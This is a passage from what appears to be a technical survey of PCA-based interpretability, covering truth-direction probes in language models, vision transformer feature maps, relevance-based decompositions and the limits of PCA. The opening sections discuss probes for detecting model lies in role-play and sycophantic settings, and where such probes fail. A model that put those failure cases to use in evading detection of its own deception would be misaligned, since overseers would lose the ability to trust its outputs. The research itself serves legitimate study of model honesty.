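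Separating the two directions also improved lie detection. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a direction for negation. It was about as accurate as logistic regression on new topics (94% vs. 95%) and more accurate on compound statements (75% vs. 70%). They also tested it on role-playing scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie. According to the paper's first version, it identified clear lies and clear truthful replies in these scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

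The two dimensions may be present only at one stage of the network's computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for the larger share. If α² and β² are proportional to these shares, the cosine formula above puts the original and negated statements' directions about 126 degrees apart at layer 7 and 90 degrees apart at layer 12. Consistent with this, probes trained on original city statements at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

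*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a single truth dimension in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction comes from a singular value decomposition of the differences between hidden states for paired true and false statements. Adding more dimensions did not separate the two any better on facts the model knows. On a varied set of factual claims, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.795, so true and false statements still overlapped considerably.

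### PCA on contrast pairs

The methods so far need labels, either to compute a direction or to average the states. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One member of such a contrast pair is true, but the method does not need to know which. One version works as follows:

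1. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state.
2. Take the difference between the two states in each pair.
3. Run PCA on the differences and classify each question by the sign of its coordinate on the first component.

Write the original difference for question i as

δᵢ = w + sᵢt + noise,

where w is the effect of the words "Yes" and "No", t is the effect of truth, and sᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. Step 1 removes w because it is the same for every question. Truth survives because it changes sides from question to question, whereas in the gender pairs the concept always runs the same way and centring would remove it.

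By the two-class formula given earlier, truth contributes a variance of |t|² when half of the correct answers are "Yes", but only 0.36|t|² when 90% are. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires some knowledge of the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can impair methods based on contrast pairs.

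The main method in the paper, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead trains a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, it minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly and PCA 70.1%. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two possible answers, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. For CCS and PCA, the researchers chose whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless direction would score slightly above 50%.

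The near tie between PCA and CCS has a simple explanation. Let X and Y be the coordinates of a pair's two states along some direction, each with an average of zero. The variance of their difference is

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E denotes an average over pairs. It is large when the coordinates are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what CCS asks of its probabilities. Schouten and Bloem (2025) made the connection closer by rewriting CCS as an eigenvector problem, with similar accuracy. The contrast pairs therefore seem to matter more than the special loss function.

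### Prominent features that are not knowledge

This procedure is not specific to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that however the questions are divided into two groups, some probe achieves the lowest possible CCS loss while predicting the group instead of the answer. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they also tested this in experiments.

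In one experiment, researchers asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The first component predicted the random word well but predicted the review's sentiment no better than chance. Although both members of a pair end in the same word, subtracting one state from the other removes only what the word adds equally to both. The word must also have changed how the model represented the difference between the two answers.

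A more realistic experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. PCA and CCS both predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. "This answer agrees with Alice" is true of exactly one member of each pair, as is "this answer is correct", so the two features have the same logical structure. In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt implied that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers, while PCA mostly remained accurate.

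Apparently harmless changes to the prompt can also affect PCA's accuracy. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, PCA was considerably more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. There is no obvious way to choose the right prompt without knowing the answers.

One can try to remove distracting features before looking for truth. Cluster-norm sorts the contrast pairs into clusters, then normalises within each cluster. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

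### Honesty prompts

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues used PCA to construct "reading vectors" for concepts, with honesty as their main example. In a typical honesty experiment, a researcher gives the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once as a dishonest one, then looks for a direction in the differences between the hidden states.

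With honesty prompts, unlike contrast pairs, every difference combines the effect of honesty with the effect of the instruction's wording. The two effects always change sign together, so a researcher cannot separate them by centring the differences, leaving them uncentred, or swapping the order in half of the pairs. The researcher needs instructions with varied wording, or a test in which the instruction conflicts with the truth of the statement.

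In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies, since these violate the user's request. Probes trained on ordinary truth did not detect these lies, and a probe trained on this dataset ranked ordinary true and false statements mostly backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Whether this is a failure depends on the probe's purpose, because a perfect detector of factual truth would also get this dataset's labels backwards.

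### Transfer across topics, formats and models

Some evidence supports a general truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues (2025) also found strong transfer across simple logical transformations, but weaker transfer to general question-answering benchmarks.

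Transfer is poorer when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. The models can check the two-city version by comparing two facts, without counting. Truth directions for arithmetic also deteriorated quickly as the number of operations increased.

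The prompt's format can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and found that, in some layers, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. Transfer between the two formats dropped sharply at particular layers. But adding the question made probes trained on arithmetic more accurate on simple facts, and differently worded questions produced very similar directions.

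A low cosine between two directions does not by itself show that they measure different things. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance matrix of the test data. In PCA coordinates, if two probes have weights aᵢ and bᵢ on component i, which has variance λᵢ, the similarity is

Σλᵢaᵢbᵢ / √(Σλᵢaᵢ² · Σλᵢbᵢ²).

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the test data, equals the correlation between their scores on that data. Suppose two principal components have variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) on them. The probes' ordinary cosine is −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.6, because the component on which they disagree varies much less than the one on which they agree.

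The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A strong relationship is expected, since probes with highly correlated scores must rank the statements similarly. The result still weakens the argument based on perpendicular directions, which Ying and colleagues attribute to Azizian and colleagues (2025), among others.

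Probes trained on ordinary truth also failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make these lies harder for probes to detect. In Llama-70B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after.

A single probe trained on all the datasets still performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of both. They report that Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

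Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and Ying and colleagues repeated their main results in smaller Llama and Qwen models. Both groups computed new directions for each new model, so their results show that similar structure recurs across models, but not that a direction found in one model works in another.

A direction that detects truth broadly may also be poor for changing answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along a general direction and several specialised ones, then compared the log probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The specialised directions raised the log probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the factual questions favour directions trained on facts. Ying and colleagues raise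 the possibility that the general direction is only a combination of specialised ones, which a probe can read but the network does not use as a unit.

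## Visual object concepts: from variance to relevance

An image network computes hidden states for positions in an image instead of tokens in a text. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, a layer with 512 filters produces a vector of 512 activations at each point of a grid. One filter's activations over the whole grid form a feature map. Researchers run PCA on activation vectors from many images. They usually sample the positions at random, because vectors from the centre alone would over-represent the subjects photographers tend to place there.

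### Components compared with neurons

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compares principal components with neurons in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It examines how completely each set of directions accounts for what a layer does, and how easily people can interpret those directions.

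Explained variance was one measure of completeness. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components covered 80% of the variance, while 2,782 individual neurons were needed to cover the same share, even when the neurons with the highest variance were chosen first. The top k components always hold at least as much variance as any k neurons, but the size of the gap shows how strongly the neurons in this layer vary together.

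For the other measure, Dey and colleagues removed directions one by one and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance did more damage than removing the same number of high-variance neurons, so AlexNet does use its leading components. But part of the difference may come from the size of the change, because 42 components carry far more variance than 42 neurons.

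In a test of interpretability, 22 people saw two rows of images for each direction. One row ran in order from one end of the direction to the other, and the other row was shuffled. Participants had to pick the row with a coherent transition. On average they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Participants could succeed by noticing a gradual change of colour, so the result does not show that the components correspond to objects.

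*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is more sceptical of PCA. It defines completeness by the accuracy of the network's predictions, and proves that principal components maximise completeness under conditions it describes as extremely stringent. The main difficulty is that two states can be close at one layer but far apart after further nonlinear processing, so a small reconstruction error does not guarantee the right prediction. The paper also considers principal components hard for people to interpret, though the AlexNet study is some evidence against this, at least for the components with the most variance.

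### Colouring an image by its components

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a hidden state for each one. A common way to display these states is to run PCA on them and use each patch's first three coordinates as its red, green and blue values. Patches with similar states get similar colours, so an object or one of its parts can stand out as a region of one colour without labels. Researchers often make such pictures for the DINO models, which are self-supervised (trained on images without labels).

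*DINOv3* (2025) introduced the latest model in this line and used this method to compare it with three others, including DINOv2 with registers. Each picture had 80 × 60 patches. The three components can be displayed in 48 ways, because their arbitrary signs give eight possibilities and there are six ways to assign them to colours. The researchers looked at all 48 and published the most visually compelling one. They found DINOv3's features sharper and less noisy than those of the other models.

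*TIPSv2* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, but this time the TIPSv2 model does better than DINOv3. In its pictures, DINOv3 gives backpacks nearly the same colour as the people wearing them and does not separate lamps from the ceiling, while TIPSv2 distinguishes both. TIPSv2 also gives all the windows of a building one colour, while DINOv3 gives them several. The DINOv3 model in this comparison had six times as many parameters and was trained on 15 times as many images.

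Both comparisons rely on the developers' judgement of a few pictures. The pictures also leave out everything beyond the third component. If a backpack differs from its wearer mainly along the fourth component, the two will have nearly the same colour even though the model represents the difference. So although a distinctly coloured region can reveal an object, the absence of such a region is weak evidence that the model does not represent the object.

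The leading components may also show patterns that come from the model instead of the image. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave DINO models images of white noise, in which every pixel is independent. They ran PCA on the patches' final-layer keys, the vectors that attention compares with queries. Since the input had no spatial structure, any pattern across the patches must have come from the model.

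They measured such patterns with Moran's I, which is near 1 when neighbouring patches have similar coordinates and near 0 when there is no spatial pattern. Their threshold for a coherent pattern on a 28 × 28 grid of patches is an I of about 0.11. In the medium-sized DINOv3 model, the leading components formed smooth waves across the image. In DINOv2 they followed the patch grid, and in the original DINO they showed only a faint gradient from top to bottom.

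In real photographs, the same directions hold 53% of the variance between patches in DINOv2, though they make up only 8% of all directions. In DINOv3, 2% of the directions hold 65%. This interferes with methods that find objects by grouping similar patches, because the similarities mostly reflect the model's own pattern. The information about objects is present in directions with less variance. When Lin and colleagues scaled the high-variance directions down to the variance of the others, the share of photographs in which one such method located an object correctly rose from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3 and from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2.

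They trace the pattern to training that requires a model to predict the features of hidden patches. Among models trained from scratch with the same data and architecture, the pattern stayed strong up to the last layer in those trained this way, but faded in those whose training applied only to the whole image. These results mainly concern the keys, whereas the DINOv3 pictures show the model's outputs, where the pattern may be weaker. Running the same analysis on an image of noise is an easy way to check.

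### Replacing variance with relevance

An image classifier gives a score for each class, so a researcher can look for directions that contribute to a particular score. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). PRCA maximises relevance to the output instead of variance, although researchers often cite the study as an example of PCA.

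The method builds on attribution, which divides a network's score for a class among its neurons or the pixels of the image. One attribution technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j receives a relevance Rⱼ, its share of the score. PRCA then uses two vectors for each input:

- The activation vector a contains the neurons' activations.
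- The context vector c contains cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ for each active neuron and zero for the others. It describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

With a simpler technique, gradient times input, c is just the gradient of the score. In either case, multiplying matching entries of a and c and adding them up gives the total relevance, aᵀc. For a subspace whose perpendicular unit vectors form the columns of U, the relevance is

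R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

For a single direction u, the relevance is (uᵀa)(uᵀc). It is large when the activations extend far along u and the output also responds to u. If the columns of several matrices together form an orthonormal basis, the relevances of their subspaces add up to aᵀc, so the change of coordinates preserves total relevance.

PRCA chooses U to maximise the average relevance over a set of inputs, usually images of one class:

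maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I.

To solve this, let M = E[acᵀ] and call the columns of U u₁, …, u_k. The average relevance is then

u₁ᵀMu₁ + … + u_kᵀMu_k.

The matrix M is usually not symmetric, but each term is a single number and so equals its own transpose, uᵀMᵀu. We can therefore replace M with the average of M and Mᵀ, which is half of

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

This matrix is symmetric, so the argument for PCA's covariance matrix carries over. In terms of its eigenvectors w₁, …, w_D, with eigenvalues ν₁ ≥ … ≥ ν_D, the average relevance is

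½(ν₁q₁ + … + ν_D q_D),

where qᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ's projection onto the subspace. Each qᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The sum is therefore largest when q is 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, so the best subspace is the span of the top k eigenvectors of Σ.

If c equals a, Σ becomes 2E[aaᵀ] and PRCA reduces to PCA without centring. Otherwise some eigenvalues can be negative, and activations along the corresponding eigenvectors are, on average, evidence against the class.

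### Two neurons again

Suppose four images produce the activations (5, 2), (−5, 2), (5, 4) and (−5, 4), and the score for a class is the second activation. The context vector is (0, 1) for every image. The variance is 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first principal component is the first axis and explains 96% of the variance. PCA without centring gives the same axis.

For PRCA, the average activation is (0, 3), and

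M = E[a]cᵀ

has a 3 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The top eigenvector of Σ is the second axis. Its relevance is 3, which is the entire average score, while the first axis has none.

PRCA does not always isolate the neuron that determines the score. Suppose the first activation is 4 higher in every image, which changes neither the variances nor the scores. The average activation is now (4, 3), and Σ has rows (0, 4) and (4, 6), with eigenvalues 8 and −2. PRCA returns the direction (1, 2)/√5, which is about 27 degrees from the second axis. The relevance of this direction is 4, which is more than the average score because the perpendicular direction has a relevance of −1.

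This happens because M combines two things:

E[acᵀ] = (covariance of a and c) + E[a]E[c]ᵀ.

When the output responds the same way to every image, the first term is zero and only the averages matter. Centring the activations, which PCA requires, would then leave nothing to analyse. PRCA therefore looks for what contributes to a class's score on average, which may be something all images of the class share.

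### Testing one relevant direction

Chormai and colleagues compared PRCA with PCA in several image classifiers, including VGG16 and NFNet-F0 on 50 ImageNet classes and ResNet18 on seven types of scene. For each class, they collected activation vectors at 20 random positions in each of 500 training images, for a total of 10,000. They projected the activations onto one direction and calculated how much each part of an image contributed to the score through that direction.

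They then removed small squares from the image, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surroundings. If the chosen direction captures what the network uses, the score should fall quickly. The next table gives the area under the resulting curve for each network and attribution technique, where lower is better. Shapley values, the other technique, average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

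| Direction | VGG16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant feature map | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 3.80 |
| All directions | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 3.60 |

With LRP, PRCA clearly beat PCA in VGG16 and NFNet-F0. In NFNet-F0, the PCA direction was worse than a random one. But PRCA's advantage was small for VGG16 with Shapley values (a difference of 0.32, with reported errors of up to 0.29) and for ResNet18 (a difference of 0.09, with errors of up to 0.42).

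The comparison also used an unusual form of PCA, computed only on images of the class in question and without subtracting the mean. In VGG16, the activations at this layer are never negative, so the mean may largely determine the first direction. The results show the benefit of using the network's response, but not how well centred PCA or PCA on a mixture of classes would do.

A single PRCA direction did better than all directions together in VGG16 with LRP (5.36 vs. 5.97). Chormai and colleagues suggest that the other directions contain signals against the class that hide some mildly relevant parts of the image. The two-neuron example shows that the position of the average activation alone can also produce a direction with negative relevance.

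In another experiment, they altered images of Tibetan terriers too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the LRP heatmap resemble that of an unrelated picture. The part of the heatmap from the first PRCA direction remained closer to the original. Adding more directions made the heatmap resemble the false one.

### Splitting a prediction into parts

A classifier may recognise an object from several things at once, and PRCA puts them all into one subspace. The companion method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole activation space into K perpendicular subspaces of equal size. For each subspace k and activation vector n, it computes the positive part of the relevance:

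R⁺(k, n) = max(0, (U_kᵀaₙ)ᵀ(U_kᵀcₙ)).

DRSA averages these values in two stages, chosen to separate distinct patterns. It first takes the root mean square over the activation vectors within each subspace. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2, so this stage favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some inputs and much less relevant for others. DRSA then averages the square roots of the subspace scores and squares the result. Scores of 9 and 1 give 4, while 5 and 5 give 5, which discourages putting all the relevance in one subspace.

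No formula gives the best subspaces directly, so the method starts from random perpendicular directions, then repeatedly changes them to increase the objective and makes them perpendicular again. Different starting points can therefore lead to different subspaces, unlike in PRCA, which solves a single eigenvector problem.

Chormai and colleagues illustrate DRSA with VGG16's score for "basketball". They split one of the network's later convolutional layers into four subspaces and drew a heatmap for each. One highlighted the court, another the players' outfits, another their faces and the last the ball. The four heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, which shows all these areas together. Most of the evidence for "basketball" in these heatmaps comes from the setting where one expects to see a ball. People labelled the subspaces by looking at the heatmaps.

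A subspace can also represent a feature that several classes share. An analysis of NFNet-F0 found eight subspaces for six kinds of butterfly. One responded to white dots, which occur on both monarchs and admirals, and another to the orange and black texture of monarchs alone.

The researchers tested whether the parts were distinct by removing the most relevant squares for all four subspaces at the same time. Lower scores are again better.

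| Subspaces | VGG16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Neurons matched to labelled concepts (NetDissect) | 3.36 | – | – |
| Directions learned from labelled concepts (IBD) | – | – | 2.57 |
| DRSA's objective without the network's response | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

The fourth row uses activations in place of context vectors, which separates the effect of relevance from the effect of the rest of the objective. Most of the improvement over random subspaces came from the rest of the objective. Adding relevance helped further in VGG16 and ResNet18 but made no difference in NFNet-F0. DRSA also did better than the two methods that use labelled concepts, though those methods have the advantage of providing names for the concepts.

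### Finding a spurious cue

A classifier can be accurate for the wrong reason. Earlier research had found that VGG16 recognises cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters, which appear on many carton photographs in its training data. An ordinary test will not reveal this if the test photographs have the same watermarks.

Chormai and colleagues split the evidence for "carton" into four subspaces. The heatmaps for one subspace highlighted the watermark, and that subspace's relevance distinguished images whose classification relied on the watermark from others with an AUROC of 0.909. An earlier method that clusters whole heatmaps reached 0.842.

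They then corrected the score by subtracting the watermark subspace's relevance wherever it exceeded its average for carton images. Subtracting all of it would also have removed other evidence that the subspace contained. To test the correction, they added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, which VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons. This lowered VGG16's accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and the correction restored 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks restored 4.8 points, but someone must know about the cue and produce such images. The correction still needs a person to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps and decide that it should not count.

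A simpler way to take the output into account is to keep the directions from a singular value decomposition and rank them by relevance, using the gradient as the context vector. In the first two-neuron example, this would move the second axis to the top, but ranking, like a mask, cannot rotate the directions.

### Decompositions without perpendicular directions

PRCA and DRSA keep PCA's requirement that directions be perpendicular. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions along which the coordinates are statistically independent. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of patterns, where neither the patterns nor the weights can be negative. This suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative, and it means that patterns can't cancel each other. NMF usually has fewer patterns than neurons and reproduces the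 activations only approximately, so unlike PCA with all its components, it doesn't give a reversible change of coordinates.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested these methods on a case where the right answer was known. They built a bank of 28 filters that respond to stripes and differ in the stripes' frequency, angle and phase (which parts are dark and which are light). ICA found directions for all three properties, PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none. The researchers suggest that PCA may have missed the angle because its directions must be perpendicular.

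They also examined the first two layers of InceptionV1, a network whose early neurons other researchers had already catalogued. They expected to find seven properties, such as stripe frequency and green-red contrast. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second. The researchers identified the properties by looking at generated images, knowing what they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

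Klindt and colleagues replaced such judgements with an automatic interpretability index. For each direction, they took the five images with the largest coordinates, used another image network to measure the similarity of every pair, and averaged the results. The similarity measure predicted people's choices in an earlier study moderately well for an early layer of a ResNet50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71. It was less accurate for later layers, so they applied the index to an early one.

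They compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and k-means, which groups activation vectors into clusters whose centres serve as directions. K-means scored highest, averaging −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (in arbitrary units, higher is better). The index may favour k-means, because a cluster centre points towards a group of similar vectors by design. It also considers only one end of each direction, although the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

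A decomposition that people find easier to interpret may describe the network less faithfully. Chormai and colleagues cite a study in which NMF gave more faithful descriptions than clustering. Klindt and colleagues found that the advantage of k-means over neurons was largest when they compared images by colour and smaller when they compared them by object category.

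## When the directions of greatest variance mislead

Reading principal components as concepts assumes that concepts lie along perpendicular directions and that the important ones account for much of the variance. Both assumptions can fail in a neural network. PCA can also produce convincing patterns from small samples or from data that merely change smoothly.

### Overlapping features

Suppose a plane contains two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (1/2, √3/2). Their strengths, a and b, are independent and have variance 1, and each hidden state is aφ₁ + bφ₂. The covariance matrix is

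S = φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ,

with rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first component points at 30 degrees, halfway between the features, and the second at 120 degrees, so neither component is a feature. The coordinates are 0.87(a + b) and 0.5(b − a), which measure the sum of the two features and their difference. Someone who labels the first component from its top inputs will see a mixture of both features and may invent a theme to cover them.

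The problem is sometimes visible in a plot. If each feature is absent from most inputs, many points lie on two lines, 30 degrees to either side of the first component. ICA can use this pattern to recover φ₁ and φ₂. But if a and b both follow a normal distribution, the points form an ellipse that their mean and covariance describe completely, so the original directions can't be recovered from the hidden states alone.

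In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate the limits of PCA with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single normal cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. They suggest a method that allows non-perpendicular directions for the mixture and a nonlinear method for the dinosaur. They also warn that more flexible methods can find structure that isn't there.

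Even when both directions are known, projecting a state onto φ₁ gives a + b/2, which mixes the two features. To read a alone, one projects onto the direction perpendicular to φ₂, at −30 degrees, but to change a alone, one adds a multiple of φ₁.

### More features than dimensions

PCA returns no more components than there are dimensions, so it cannot give a separate component for every feature of a network that uses superposition. The network can still tell such features apart, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values, which recovers the features exactly. If two features are active at the same strength, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU output has half the correct strength for both. If all three are active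 at the same strength, they cancel out.

PCA can find only two components in this example, and even those are arbitrary when the three features are equally common and equally strong, because the variance is then the same in every direction of the plane.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that superposition may depend less on sparsity than on mutual exclusivity, which is common among features. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "under". They trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features were in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group. The network reconstructed all but 6% of the variance. Features from the same group overlapped, but those from different groups were perpendicular. The space could therefore be divided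 into two subspaces, one for each group, even though 12 components are too few to give each of the 40 features its own.

### Components that change between samples

If two eigenvalues are close, the components can rotate within their plane from one sample to the next. Suppose the true variances along two perpendicular directions are λ₁ = 2.0 and λ₂ = 1.9. In a sample of N inputs, the covariance between the two coordinates will not be exactly zero. For normally distributed data, its typical size is

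e ≈ √(λ₁λ₂/N).

If the two sample variances are correct, this error rotates the computed components by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₁ − λ₂).

With 1,000 inputs, e is about 0.06 and θ is about 25 degrees. Errors in the sample variances can also be larger than the gap of 0.1 between them, so the components may swap places. Climate scientists, who use PCA to find recurring weather patterns, call this mode swapping. If the variances were 18 and 2, the components would rotate by less than 1 degree with the same number of inputs.

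One can detect the problem by recomputing the components on different inputs. For hidden states of tokens, the two samples should contain different texts. Comparing the components one by one can make a stable result look unstable, so comparing the subspaces they span is better. If the rows of a matrix A are k components from one sample and the rows of B are k components from the other, the singular values of ABᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

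For example, if two components from the second sample are rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane as those from the first, each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its counterpart, but both principal angles are zero. If one component is the same in both samples and the other is orthogonal to its counterpart, the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

The cutoff k should fall at a gap between eigenvalues, because a cutoff between two close eigenvalues makes the subspace unstable. Large subspaces also overlap by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. When the subspace is stable but its individual components are not, researchers should interpret and intervene on the subspace as a whole.

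### Variance is not importance

In the earlier four-state example, the component with 90% of the variance had no effect on the answer. Networks can also rely on features that account for very little of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of the same input. In one experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, including on new inputs. Each feature determined one output, so neither was more important to the task.

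Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in a network's last hidden layer, while a hard one explained only about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one. When only these two components were kept, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature took at least four components. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in later components.

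The hard feature's small variance did not make it less effective. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along the mean difference for one feature at a time. They could flip either answer for every test input without changing the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. Larger weights in the next layer can compensate for small variance.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". These calculations have different intermediate results, which can explain variance that the final result does not. Training on the hard feature first and also counting the variance explained by every pattern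 of its four inputs eliminated the gap.

Features present in 10% of inputs also accounted for less variance than those present in 50%, which the earlier two-class formula partly predicts. In transformers, features tended to account for more variance if their values appeared earlier in the model's output or if they had more possible values.

The bias is hard to correct for because its direction can change. In some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. In one image task, colour accounted for more variance than shape in ordinary convolutional networks, but less in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, even though both kinds of network learned colour more easily. These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of a ResNet trained on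 ImageNet in which simpler features tended to be more important to its decisions, so variance may be a better guide to a feature's importance in some natural tasks.

Interventions can confirm that the network uses a component, but a researcher who tests only the top components will never test the features they miss. Giving every direction equal weight would not help much, since all but two dimensions of the small network's last hidden layer are irrelevant to its output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of that behaviour the known features explain. In the two-feature experiment, a separate accuracy score for each feature shows what the top two components leave out.

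In principle, a network's computations could be much harder to see. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so no simple analysis of the intermediate results would reveal the information it uses. But this is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

### Simplified networks on new data

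A network reduced to its top components may match the original on familiar inputs but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict which closing bracket came next in strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers then projected the second layer's attention keys and queries onto their top singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training strings.

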